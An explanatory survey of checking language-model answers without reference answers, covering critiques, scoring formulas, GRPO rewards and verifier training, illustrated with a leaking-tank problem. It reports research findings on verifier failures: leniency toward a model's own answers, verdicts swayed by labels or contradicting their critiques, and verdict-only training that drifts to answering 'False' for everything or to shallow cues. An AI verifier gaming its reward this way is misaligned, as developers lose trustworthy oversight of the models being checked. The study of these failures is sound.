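# Checking model answers without a reference, using model-written critiques and judgements

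## What it means to check an answer without a reference

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes answers to the questions and tasks people give it. Some of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often read as smoothly as the right ones. Anyone who wants to rely on the answers, or to train the model to give better ones, needs a way to tell which are right. Checking them has to take little human effort, because a training run produces far more answers than people can read.

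The ordinary way to check an answer is to compare it with something already trusted. An exam has an answer key. Code has unit tests, short programs that run it and compare its output with the output it should give. A formal proof has a proof checker, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Somebody first has to solve the problem, write the tests or put the theorem into a formal language. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a check. Its acceptance of an answer should be a reliable sign that the answer is true, it should take far less work than producing the answer, and a model trained against it should not be able to earn reward for false claims. By that standard, good checks exist only where proof software, program execution or the rules of a game can determine whether an answer is correct.

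Most of what people ask a model is hard to check by rule against a reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, list chemistry, healthcare, law and economics among the fields that rule-based checking does not naturally cover. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that relying on well-structured reference answers also limits how much material a developer can train on. Even when a reference answer exists, a simple program may reject "1.6" because the reference is "8/5", and Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, call such matching brittle for this reason. A request like "write a travel post about Hawaii" has no reference answer. Other questions have one right answer, but nobody has worked it out yet.

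What remains is to have a language model do the checking.

### The terms, and a leaking tank

One example is the problem of how long an empty tank takes to reach 180 litres if it takes in 12 litres a minute and leaks 3. Response A is "180/9 = 20 minutes", and response B is "180/12 = 15 minutes". A is right because the tank gains only 9 litres a minute after the leak, which B ignores.

The question about the tank is the query, and A and B are responses, including their reasoning as well as their final figures. A reference answer is one that somebody holds to be correct in advance, here "20 minutes". A checker that has it can reject B just by comparing 15 with 20. If there is no reference answer, the checker has only the query and the response to work from. It might write: "The leak removes 3 litres a minute, so the tank gains 9. After 15 minutes it holds 135 litres, not 180." This text is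 a critique, which explains what is right or wrong in a response and why. The verdict that follows, "incorrect", is the judgement. The verifier is the model that reads the query and the response and produces the judgement; the literature also uses "evaluator", "judge" and "critic" with much the same meaning.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines checking as a function. Its inputs are a protocol p, which sets the kind of evaluation and its criteria, a question q, and a set R of one or more responses. Its outputs are a critique c and a judgement j. The judgement can be a verdict on one response, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two responses. The protocol may also specify that the verifier should omit the critique. In reference-free checking, R contains only the candidate response, while reference-based checking adds a reference to R.

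### Three ways of doing without

"Without a reference" can mean several things, and the differences matter when someone reports that a method needs no answers.

Checking an answer without a reference often means only that no reference is present at the time of checking. The verifier may still have been trained with reference answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), each training item consists of a query, a candidate solution and a label that records whether the solution matches the reference. The model is given the query and the solution, and is rewarded if its judgement matches the label. Xu and colleagues built part of their training data in a similar way, by sampling up to 20 responses to a question and grading each against a known answer. A verifier trained this way can then judge answers to problems that no one has solved, though its training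 relied on problems with known answers.

A stricter meaning also rules out references in training the verifier. The simplest version prompts an existing model. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) prints one such prompt in full. It shows an instruction and two outputs, asks which output follows the instruction better, and tells the judge to check facts, ignore the order of the outputs, and reply only with the name of the winner. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, likewise prompted off-the-shelf models to verify solutions, without training them for the task. However, several of their models had gone through extra training in reasoning, which developers commonly do with answer keys, so references may have shaped the verifier indirectly.

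Some methods called "verifier-free" still need a reference answer for every query. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the model being trained writes its reasoning about the tank. The method then attaches the reference answer, "20 minutes", and computes the probability that the model would give that answer after that reasoning. This probability is the reward, so reasoning that subtracts the leak earns more than reasoning that omits it. The method uses no verifier, but it cannot compute the reward without the reference answer. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses "verifier-free" differently, to mean copying a larger model's reasoning into a smaller one.

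*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares scoring with and without a reference on the same 104,160 responses to competition mathematics. The measure is the chance that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. This chance was 0.983 for a verifier given the reference and 0.871 for one without it, which is the only option when nobody knows the answer. The two verifiers used different models, so the gap is not purely the effect of the reference.

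### Four outcomes

A yes-or-no check has four possible outcomes. If the verifier accepts Response A, which is correct, the result is a true positive, and if it rejects A, the result is a false negative. If it rejects Response B, which is wrong, the result is a true negative, and if it accepts B, the result is a false positive.

Over many responses, these outcomes give two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier judges correct, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong responses that it judges wrong. Many papers report the false positive rate instead, which is one minus the true negative rate. *LUMOS* (2026) defines plain accuracy as the share of all checks that are either true positives or true negatives.

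A verifier can have high accuracy even if it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 queries correctly and the verifier approves every answer. Its accuracy is 90%, its true positive rate is 100% and its true negative rate is zero. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) correct for this in *The Future of Facts* by subtracting the accuracy a verifier would get by always choosing the more common case. In this example, a verifier would need more than 90% accuracy to score above zero.

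Researchers need references to compute these rates, because they have to know which responses are correct. They therefore hide the references from the verifier. In *Verification Mirage*, for example, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reference answers to establish which candidates were right but never showed those answers to the verifier. This is a fair test of reference-free checking on questions that have references. Assuming that the same rates hold on questions without references is an extrapolation, and it is probably less reliable when those questions differ more from the ones tested.

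### What a judgement is for

The mildest use is choosing among responses, because a mistake gives the user one bad answer but doesn't change the model. In best-of-N, a model writes N responses to one query, a verifier scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Alternatively, the model keeps generating responses until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues show that if the model can retry indefinitely, the accuracy of the accepted responses approaches the verifier's precision, the share of its acceptances that are correct. They define the verifier's gain as that precision minus the model's accuracy without the verifier. A verifier that accepts both tank answers has a gain of zero.

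Judgements can also become labels on training samples. A developer collects many responses to problems like the tank problem, has the verifier mark each one, and later trains a model on them. The model may imitate only the responses marked correct, or it may learn from pairs in which one response was judged better than the other. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this use as closely related to selection, except that selection looks for the best line of reasoning, while training can draw on both good and bad ones. A false positive does more damage in training than in selection, because Response B enters the data as an example to follow. Label precision, the share of samples labelled correct that really are, falls as such errors become more common.

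The most demanding use is as a reward during training. The model in training is called the policy. It answers a query, the verifier judges the answer, and the training method adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that each result can count as better or worse than expected. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same query, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives response i the advantage

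A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. In the basic version every token (word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. A positive value pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative value pushes it down, with a limit on how far one update can go.

Suppose the policy answers the tank problem four times, twice with the correct 20 minutes and twice with 15, and each response gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. With a perfect verifier, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the 15s, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three accepted responses then get about +0.58 each, and the remaining 15 gets about −1.73. Training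 pushes the policy towards the mistaken response as strongly as towards each correct one, because it has no other information about which responses are correct. If the verifier accepts all four, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a version of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

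### Where the practice came from

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a paper from OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on critiques that people had written, mostly of summaries. They aimed to help human checkers rather than replace them. Checkers who could read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The same models could also judge whether an answer had flaws without writing a critique. The researchers scored this judgement as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with these scores as models got larger, and suspected that the models had relevant knowledge they did not put into words.

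A year later, language models began to replace the human checker. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had language models grade chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It was worse at judging answers to maths questions. In one case, wrong answers misled it into a wrong judgement on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. In a small test on ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, it failed 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt and 3 times out of 20 when it also had a reference solution.

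Researchers had already trained verifiers for the job by then, but these usually gave a number without an explanation. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained theirs to write out its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct. One of their examples resembles the leaking tank problem. A solution to a word problem overlooks the word "each" and so counts one streaming subscription instead of two. A verifier that gave only a number scored the solution 0.999, or almost certainly correct, while the one that wrote out its reasoning found the mistake. The researchers used a reference solution to help produce the training critiques, but the verifier was never given one, in training or in use.

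### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer without a reference depends on a model being able to recognise a right answer it could not reliably have produced. There are decent grounds to expect this, since checking can be easier than solving. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Solving one requires a search that checking a finished grid does not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) links this to the P versus NP question in computer science by noting that any checker can be turned into a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference therefore lies in how much computation the search takes, and P versus NP is the question of whether that search can in general be avoided. Reasoning in many steps looks similar. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*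 (2026) argues that the solver has to discover a whole chain of deductions that holds together, while the checker only has to test whether the links of a given chain are valid.

In experiments on plain facts, Davidson and colleagues found that models could consistently tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could supply the answer themselves. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training went on. When the researchers changed a fact and trained on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked for it but also kept confirming the old one.

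The argument from search fits problems that have a quick and exact test, such as sudoku, but reference-free checking matters most where there is no such test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* acknowledges that in those domains the verifier gives only an approximate judgement of quality, so using it to choose answers raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one answer is good.

The tank problem shows a deeper difficulty. A verifier can check Response B by multiplying the rate by the time and seeing whether the result is 180, but this works only if it uses the right rate. A verifier that overlooks the leak multiplies 12 by 15, gets 180 and approves the answer, because it has repeated the solver's mistake. Substituting an answer back is a good way to catch arithmetic slips, but it can't catch a misreading that the solver and verifier share.

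A solver and a verifier often share misreadings when they are the same model. Jin and colleagues tested six models on questions about medical images and adjusted for each verifier's general leniency. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was the model's own, by a factor of between 2.3 and 8.5. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again mostly failed to help, because when the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. Images may be an unfavourable case, because the verifier has to look for the same detail that the solver missed. Yet *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar weakness in difficult mathematics, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest true negative rate on its own responses. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that a verifier from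 a different model family generally helped more than the solver checking itself.

Using a different model is one way to keep the solver's mistake out of the check, and asking a different question is another. Jin and colleagues had more success when they reduced a proposed answer to one small observation that could prove it false, and had a fresh copy of the model make that observation without seeing the proposed answer. Their first trial caught 24% of the false acceptances but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. For the tank, the question would be how much water has leaked by minute 15. The answer is 45 litres, and a verifier that has had to write that number down is much less likely to approve Response B.

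## How a model writes a critique and reaches a judgement

A verifier writes its critique one token at a time, and each token depends on the instructions, the query, the response and the critique so far. Once a verifier has written that 45 litres leak out, approving Response B next would contradict the sentence before it.

### The prompt and the critique

The prompt contains the query, the response, instructions for checking the response, and a fixed format for the verdict so that a small program can find it. A typical prompt, in *Critique to Verify* (2025), requires a numbered analysis of a solution and a last line containing only "True" or "False". Another, in *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), has the verifier finish by filling in "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". A stricter prompt for mathematical proofs, in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification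 And Selection* (2025), requires the verifier to stop at the first error, describe its cause, suggest a correction and put the judgement between tags.

Let x be the whole prompt, c₁ to c_T the tokens of the critique c, and j the judgement. The probability that the model writes this critique and then this judgement is

p(c, j | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_T | x, c₁, …, c_{T−1}) · p(j | x, c)

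The model usually draws each token at random from these probabilities, so a second run can produce a different critique and a different judgement. In the last factor, the judgement depends on the prompt as well as the critique. The procedure does not guarantee that the judgement will agree with the critique.

Here are three critiques a verifier might write of Response B, which gave 180/12 = 15 minutes. The first is specific and correct, and a reader can check it in seconds: "The response divides by 12, which is only the inflow. The leak takes out 3 litres a minute, so the divisor should be 9."

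The second critique is vague: "The approach is reasonable, but the solution may not account for every condition, and the rates need more care." If the verdict is "No", the judgement is right, but the same words would fit most wrong answers, and a careless verifier could write them about Response A. *ScalePRM* (2025) prompts a model to write a meta-critique, which is a critique of another verifier's work. The prompt lists this kind of fault, where the label is correct but the explanation is incorrect or incomplete.

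The third critique is mistaken: "The tank fills at 12 litres a minute, a figure that already allows for the leak. 12 × 15 = 180, so the answer is correct." It mentions the leak and multiplies correctly, but it approves a wrong answer. It is as specific as the first critique, so specificity is poor evidence of truth. But a specific critique gives readers something to check, and anyone who checks this one against the query will see that 12 litres a minute is the inflow alone.

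### From a verdict to a number

A training method or a ranking needs a number. The simplest comes from a parser, a short program that looks for the verdict in its agreed place:

s = 1 if the parser reads "Yes", and 0 if it reads "No"

Output that the parser can't read needs a rule of its own, and developers commonly count it as a failure.

The second method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible verdicts once the critique is finished:

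s = p(Yes | x, c) / (p(Yes | x, c) + p(No | x, c))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. The OpenAI researchers who trained models to critique summaries used this ratio without a critique, which is equivalent to leaving c empty.

The third method runs the verifier K times, with a fresh critique each time, and takes the mean:

s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

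Suppose that three of four critiques of Response B identify the leak and end with "Yes" scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, while the fourth is the mistaken critique above and ends with 0.96. The mean is 0.26. Any single run would have looked almost certain, because the verdict follows a critique that already argues for one side. Only repeated runs reveal the uncertainty, which was over which critique the model would write.

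Repetition has a limit, which Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, state in statistical terms: the variance of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/K, but its bias stays the same. A verifier that misreads the leak every time will still misread it on the hundredth run. Their own method combines the second and third formulas and extends them to a longer scale. With M criteria, K runs and G possible scores,

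R = (1 / MK) · Σₘ Σₖ Σ_g pₘₖ(v_g) · φ(v_g)

where v_g is the token for one score, pₘₖ(v_g) is its probability for criterion m on run k, and φ(v_g) is its value as a number. An ordinary verifier reports only the most likely score, whereas this formula takes the average over all of them. With one criterion, one run and two tokens, "Yes" worth 1 and "No" worth 0, it reduces to the probability of "Yes".

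Kwok and colleagues tested the formula on attempts at computer-terminal tasks, comparing a successful attempt with a failed one each time. Ordinary scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while averaged scores never tied. A single run with averaged scores picked the successful attempt 74.7% of the time, about as often as 16 runs with ordinary scores. Using 16 runs with averaged scores raised the rate to 77.5%. In a separate test, splitting correctness into three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any single criterion.

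In one of their cases, two attempts to speed up a database query differed in whether the agent had properly checked its result. Over 100 runs, a verifier using a five-point scale ranked the better attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Averaging the five scores, weighted by their probabilities, ranked the better attempt higher in 69 runs, and doing the same on a 20-point scale raised this to 77. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given only about 56 correct rankings, so the probabilities did contain information. But the ordinary verifier never preferred the worse attempt, while the averaged one did so in 23 runs even on the 20-point scale. Averaging is a good trade-off for someone who must choose one of the two attempts, but a poorer one if they could set the pair aside.

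### One response, two responses, steps or a checklist

Of these formats, only judging one response alone directly tests whether the answer is right, so it can reject every candidate. Its weakness is that the scoring scale may shift between runs, so a response that gets an 8 in one run may not be better than one that gets a 7 in another.

Comparing two responses side by side avoids the need for a scale and makes small differences easier to see. *TrustJudge* (2025) prompts the model to write a short comparison and then answer "[A]", "[B]" or, for a tie, "[C]", and to ignore the order and length of the responses. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a set of mostly reasoning tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better response 74.8% of the time when it compared them side by side and 61.9% when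 it scored each separately. Some of that gap may come from ties, since separate scores can be equal. A side-by-side comparison can't reveal that both responses are wrong. If Response B is compared with "180/3 = 60 minutes", a verifier may reasonably prefer B even though B is also wrong.

The two formats can also contradict each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models score each answer twice, then checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. Disagreement was widespread. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most but still did poorly on the harder questions. A developer who has tested a verifier in one format therefore knows less than they might expect about its performance in the other.

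A verifier can also judge each step in turn. *OPV* (2025) prompts the verifier to give the number of the wrong step, or −1 if there is none, and warns it that a solution may correct an apparent error later. This format can catch a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning, such as two errors that cancel out, and it locates the error. It is weaker at catching omissions. The only step in Response B, 180/12 = 15, is correct arithmetic, but the response omits a subtraction. The verifier will detect this only by comparing the step with the query.

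In *Hard2Verify*, three models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right when solving. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models did better than that. The comparison doesn't show how many of the wrong steps they caught.

A checklist suits tasks with no single right answer, such as the travel post about Hawaii. Each criterion k has a weight w_k and receives a verdict z_k, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual way to combine them:

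r = Σₖ w_k · [z_k = True] / Σₖ max(w_k, 0)

The square bracket equals 1 when the criterion is met and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, which lowers the score without adding to the maximum. For the tank, a checklist might have "takes the leak into account" with weight 3, "shows the calculation" with weight 1 and "answers in minutes" with weight 1. Response A scores 1 and Response B scores 2/5. If the checklist's writer had also forgotten the leak, B would score full marks. If the checklist included "the answer is 20 minutes", it would contain a reference answer.

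Zhang, Li and colleagues varied how the verifier applied such lists of criteria to medical and scientific questions. Checking all the criteria in one call is cheaper than making a separate call for each, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller of the two verifiers more lenient, especially on criteria early and midway through the list. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 did not consistently improve accuracy, but it made the verdicts more repeatable in seven of the eight settings. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, so an error that those three shared would count as correct.

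### Solving again or inspecting the steps

A verifier can solve the problem itself and compare answers, or it can examine the response. Solving the problem doesn't require understanding the response, but the verifier has to be able to solve it, and a mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong. Examining the response can reveal a false step even when the verifier doesn't know the answer, but the verifier may follow the reasoning so closely that it accepts an assumption in the response that it shares.

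Developers often want a verifier to inspect the answer it is given rather than solve the problem again. A prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the verifier to check algebraic steps, substitute proposed solutions back and look at edge cases, without producing a new solution. The same prompt refers to an expected answer, so it isn't a clean case of reference-free checking. Xu and colleagues, who built the Foundational Automatic Evaluators, kept these models from writing their own reference answers. They argue that a wrong reference can badly mislead the judgement, and that writing one turns the easier task of checking an answer back into the harder task of producing one.

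A model may not do what its prompt asks. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that existing models tended to solve the problem again even when told to verify the answer without re-solving it. They collected examples of both kinds of verification, filtered out the bad ones, and compared the results on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
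|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Solving again | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inspecting | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Solving again | 90.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Inspecting | 76.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solving again | 91.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Inspecting | 82.8% | 68.0% |

Solving the problem again gave every model higher overall accuracy than inspecting the answer, but inspection caught more of the wrong answers. Ma and colleagues suspect that a model solving the problem again is swayed by the solution it has just read. That may not fully explain the result, since the models that looked at medical images mostly repeated their errors even when the first answer was hidden. The models in the table were also small models from 2024, each checking its own answers. It is an open question whether the much stronger models of 2026 still tend to solve the problem again,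 and whether they still miss more wrong answers when they do.

### Why a judgement may not follow from its critique

Xu, Chen and colleagues give an example in which the query asked for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. An ordinary Qwen3-8B verifier counted 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second. It then chose the second, writing that it had more Os and followed the instruction more closely, although by its own counts the first had more. A program counted 58 and 60, both above the minimum, and found that the second response wasn't all in capitals, so the first was the right choice.

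A verdict can also depart from the critique altogether. The last factor in the formula above, p(j | x, c), includes the prompt, so the verdict can draw on things in the prompt that the critique never mentions. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for this by having models compare pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from older software. They kept the texts fixed and changed only the labels, which were absent, true, swapped, or replaced by an impressive but meaningless badge. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted with the labels. Their remedy makes the verifier write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, before it states any preference. They then lock the notes, and the scores have to come from the notes alone. In principle, this replaces p(j | x, c) with p(j | c), and it made the verdicts markedly more stable.

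Zhang, Li and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice. Putting the verdict before the critique made the two agree more often in seven of eight settings, and gave the best accuracy of the three arrangements they tried in five of eight. It also made the verifier more lenient, so it accepted more good answers and more bad ones. They suggest that when a weak verifier writes an inaccurate critique first, the critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. This is plausible for a model with 3 billion parameters, one of the two they used. But the higher agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verifier can simply fit its critique to a verdict it has already given. For a verifier whose critiques are usually sound, Tapwal and colleagues' order seems safer.

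Asking for a critique can also change the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The models often rejected correct code, and they made more misjudgements when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Those prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation itself is very unlikely to have caused the errors. Being asked to explain a fault seems to have been enough to make the models find one.

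### Critiques that make a testable claim

One way to deal with a critique that can't be trusted on its own is to require a claim that someone else can test. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define a critique as a claim together with a witness, an object that proves the claim and can be checked without understanding the whole answer. A witness might be a counterexample, a violated constraint or a failing test. In a critique of Response B, it could be the line "15 × 12 − 15 × 3 = 135, not 180".

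The protocol allows three kinds of claim. An incorrectness claim identifies an error in the answer. An ill-posedness claim identifies a flaw in the question, such as two readings that lead to different answers. An obscurity claim identifies a gap so large that nobody could check the answer with reasonable effort. The checker has a limited budget and returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". The protocol counts an answer as correct if no critic produces a valid claim of incorrectness or obscurity against it. A valid demonstration of an error proves the answer wrong, but an answer may also pass because the critics who tried missed its errors.

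In the experiment, eight models each wrote a question and an answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for 352 questions. A question stayed in only if its author's answer survived critiques from all the other models. The other models then answered it, and the author could accept or critique each answer. After a short debate, the models not involved voted on the critique's claim, and any claim without a unanimous vote went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. This took about 90 hours of human work.

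The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with results from three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. Replacing the human adjudicators with a model as weak as GPT-3.5 barely changed the ranking. Marro and colleagues also used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. The models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, but their critiques agreed with the stronger model 88% to 96% of the time, so even the worst solvers critiqued fairly well.

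A good ranking can hide many errors on single answers, though. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so each of those pairs contained at least one wrong answer that no critic had proved wrong. The figure was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. Two strong models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the low figure is only weak evidence that their answers are correct. The method also needs a subject in which a witness can prove an error. Mathematics and code mostly meet this condition, unlike most of the travel post.

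*RLAC* (2025) uses the same idea to train a model. Its starting point is that a long answer is correct only if it meets every requirement, and that checking them all is expensive or impossible. But if every requirement gets a 1 when met and a 0 when not, the answer as a whole is worth the lowest of these values, so it is enough to find one that fails. A critic model therefore names the single likeliest failure, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program, and an outside validator tests that one claim. If a is the answer to a task s, k the requirement the critic chooses, and R(s, a, k) the validator's result, training seeks

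max over the generator, min over the critic, of the average R(s, a, k)

The generator gains when the claimed failure turns out to be false, and the critic gains when it is real.

This method raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training with a check on every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many validator calls. In programming, the method ran about 192,000 tests, while a competing method that ran every test needed 7.86 million. The method's average score was still slightly higher (53.2 against 52.3 from one starting model, and 56.6 against 55.9 from another).

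Both the validator's verdicts and the critic's training mattered. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, a smaller model ended up slightly worse than before training. With a fixed critic, 82.5% of the model's facts were correct, against 81.7% for the full method, but the model achieved this by stating fewer facts. In the programming test, the fixed critic's success at exposing real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds as the generator learned to avoid its habits. The critic works without a reference answer, but for biographies the validator looked the facts up in Wikipedia. The method therefore reduces how often training has to consult a trusted source, but still depends on having one.

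### Verifiers that run code

Sometimes the verifier can do the testing itself. Xu, Chen and colleagues built TIR-Judge, a verifier that can pause its critique up to three times to write a short Python program, run it and read the result. This is how it correctly counted the Os in the letter to a friend, a kind of count that language models are notoriously bad at.

Access to Python alone did little for small models. When Qwen3-8B scored responses one at a time, the tool lowered its accuracy on the main test from 61.1% to 56.7%, and its accuracy when comparing pairs barely changed. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash gained three to five points without special training. The 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge was trained to use the tool, and earned full reward only when its judgement was correct, its format was readable and its code ran without errors. It reached about 70% on single responses and 73% to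 76% on pairs. To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of training, the researchers also trained a version on the same data with code switched off. The version with code was better at reasoning and at checking exact instructions, but slightly worse on ordinary conversation and safety, where there is little to compute.

On the tank problem, a program would check the arithmetic but not the harder part, which is whether the calculation accounts for the leak. A verifier that has overlooked the leak will still approve Response B, and the program's result will make that approval look more authoritative. Jin and Chen partly avoid this problem in code review by testing the critique as well as the program. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the same tests, which can show that the original already worked. The filter needs tests that somebody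 has already written or can derive from the specification.

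## How verifiers are trained to write useful critiques

A judgement is easy to reward when somebody knows the right answer, but the critique has no label. For example, a specific critique and a vague critique of Response B, the 15-minute answer to the tank problem, can both end in "incorrect", and an answer key can't be used to tell which is better. Developers therefore score something else and hope that good critiques come with it. What they choose to score affects the kind of critique they get and whether they need reference answers for training.

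### Scoring only the verdict

The simplest reward ignores what the critique says:

R = 1 if the judgement matches the label, and 0 otherwise

Training then makes every token of a rewarded output more likely, including the tokens of the critique. If sound critiques lead to correct verdicts more often than unsound ones, training should favor them over many samples. This works well for teaching a model to solve problems, because few bad solutions reach the right number by luck. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that lucky guesses are far more common when a verifier chooses between two responses. A verifier that picks at random is right half the time, and training reinforces whatever critique came before each lucky verdict.

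Imbalanced labels make this worse. When about 75% of the training solutions in *Critique to Verify* were wrong, the verifier soon drifted towards answering "False" for every solution, which earns an average reward of 0.75 without any checking. Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions solved the problem.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how far verifiers share the reasons that people give for a verdict. They started from pairs of responses that experts had compared and commented on. GPT-5 split each comment into separate reasons, and the researchers kept the cases with three to seven of them. Each verifier listed its own five main reasons and then chose a response. Another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once, and scored every match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons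 that the verifier recovered:

RC = (1/N) · Σₖ Sₖ / Hₖ

Here N is the number of comparisons, Hₖ is the number of human reasons in comparison k, and Sₖ is the total score of the best matching.

The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. One query asked for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Both models picked the same response as the expert. o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons and identified that the losing response broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini matched none of the expert's reasons. It credited the winner for its emoji and for a heading that said the adverts were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

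A score of 0.4 can understate how good a verifier's reasons were, because the verifier gets no credit for a real fault that the expert overlooked, and five reasons can't cover a list of seven. Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. Training on verdicts alone lowered consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on the kind of material used in training, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that careful checking hardly affected the reward, so the model replaced it with simpler cues.

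Verdict-only training needs a label for every item, which comes from a reference answer or a human preference.

### Scoring the revision

A critique that identifies a real fault should help someone correct it, and a developer can often test the correction automatically. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called CTRL on this idea. A solver writes a program y₀, the verifier writes a critique c, and the solver uses the critique to write a revised program y₁. Only the verifier changes in training. Its reward is

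R(c) = 1 if y₁ passes every unit test, and 0 otherwise

The verifier writes a group of critiques of each program, and GRPO reinforces those that lead to passing revisions when revisions from others in the group fail the tests. Helpful critiques are rare initially, so the researchers first fine-tuned the verifier on critiques that a model wrote with access to the test results.

Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests on its own. With one round of critiques, it solved 8.36% when it wrote the critiques itself without training, and 11.76% when the trained verifier wrote them. An untrained verifier that could read the test results also reached 11.76%, so training roughly made up for not seeing those results. Five rounds with the trained verifier raised the solve rate to 16.24%. The trained verifier also helped GPT-4o, a stronger solver, which improved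 from 20.61% to 23.03% in one round.

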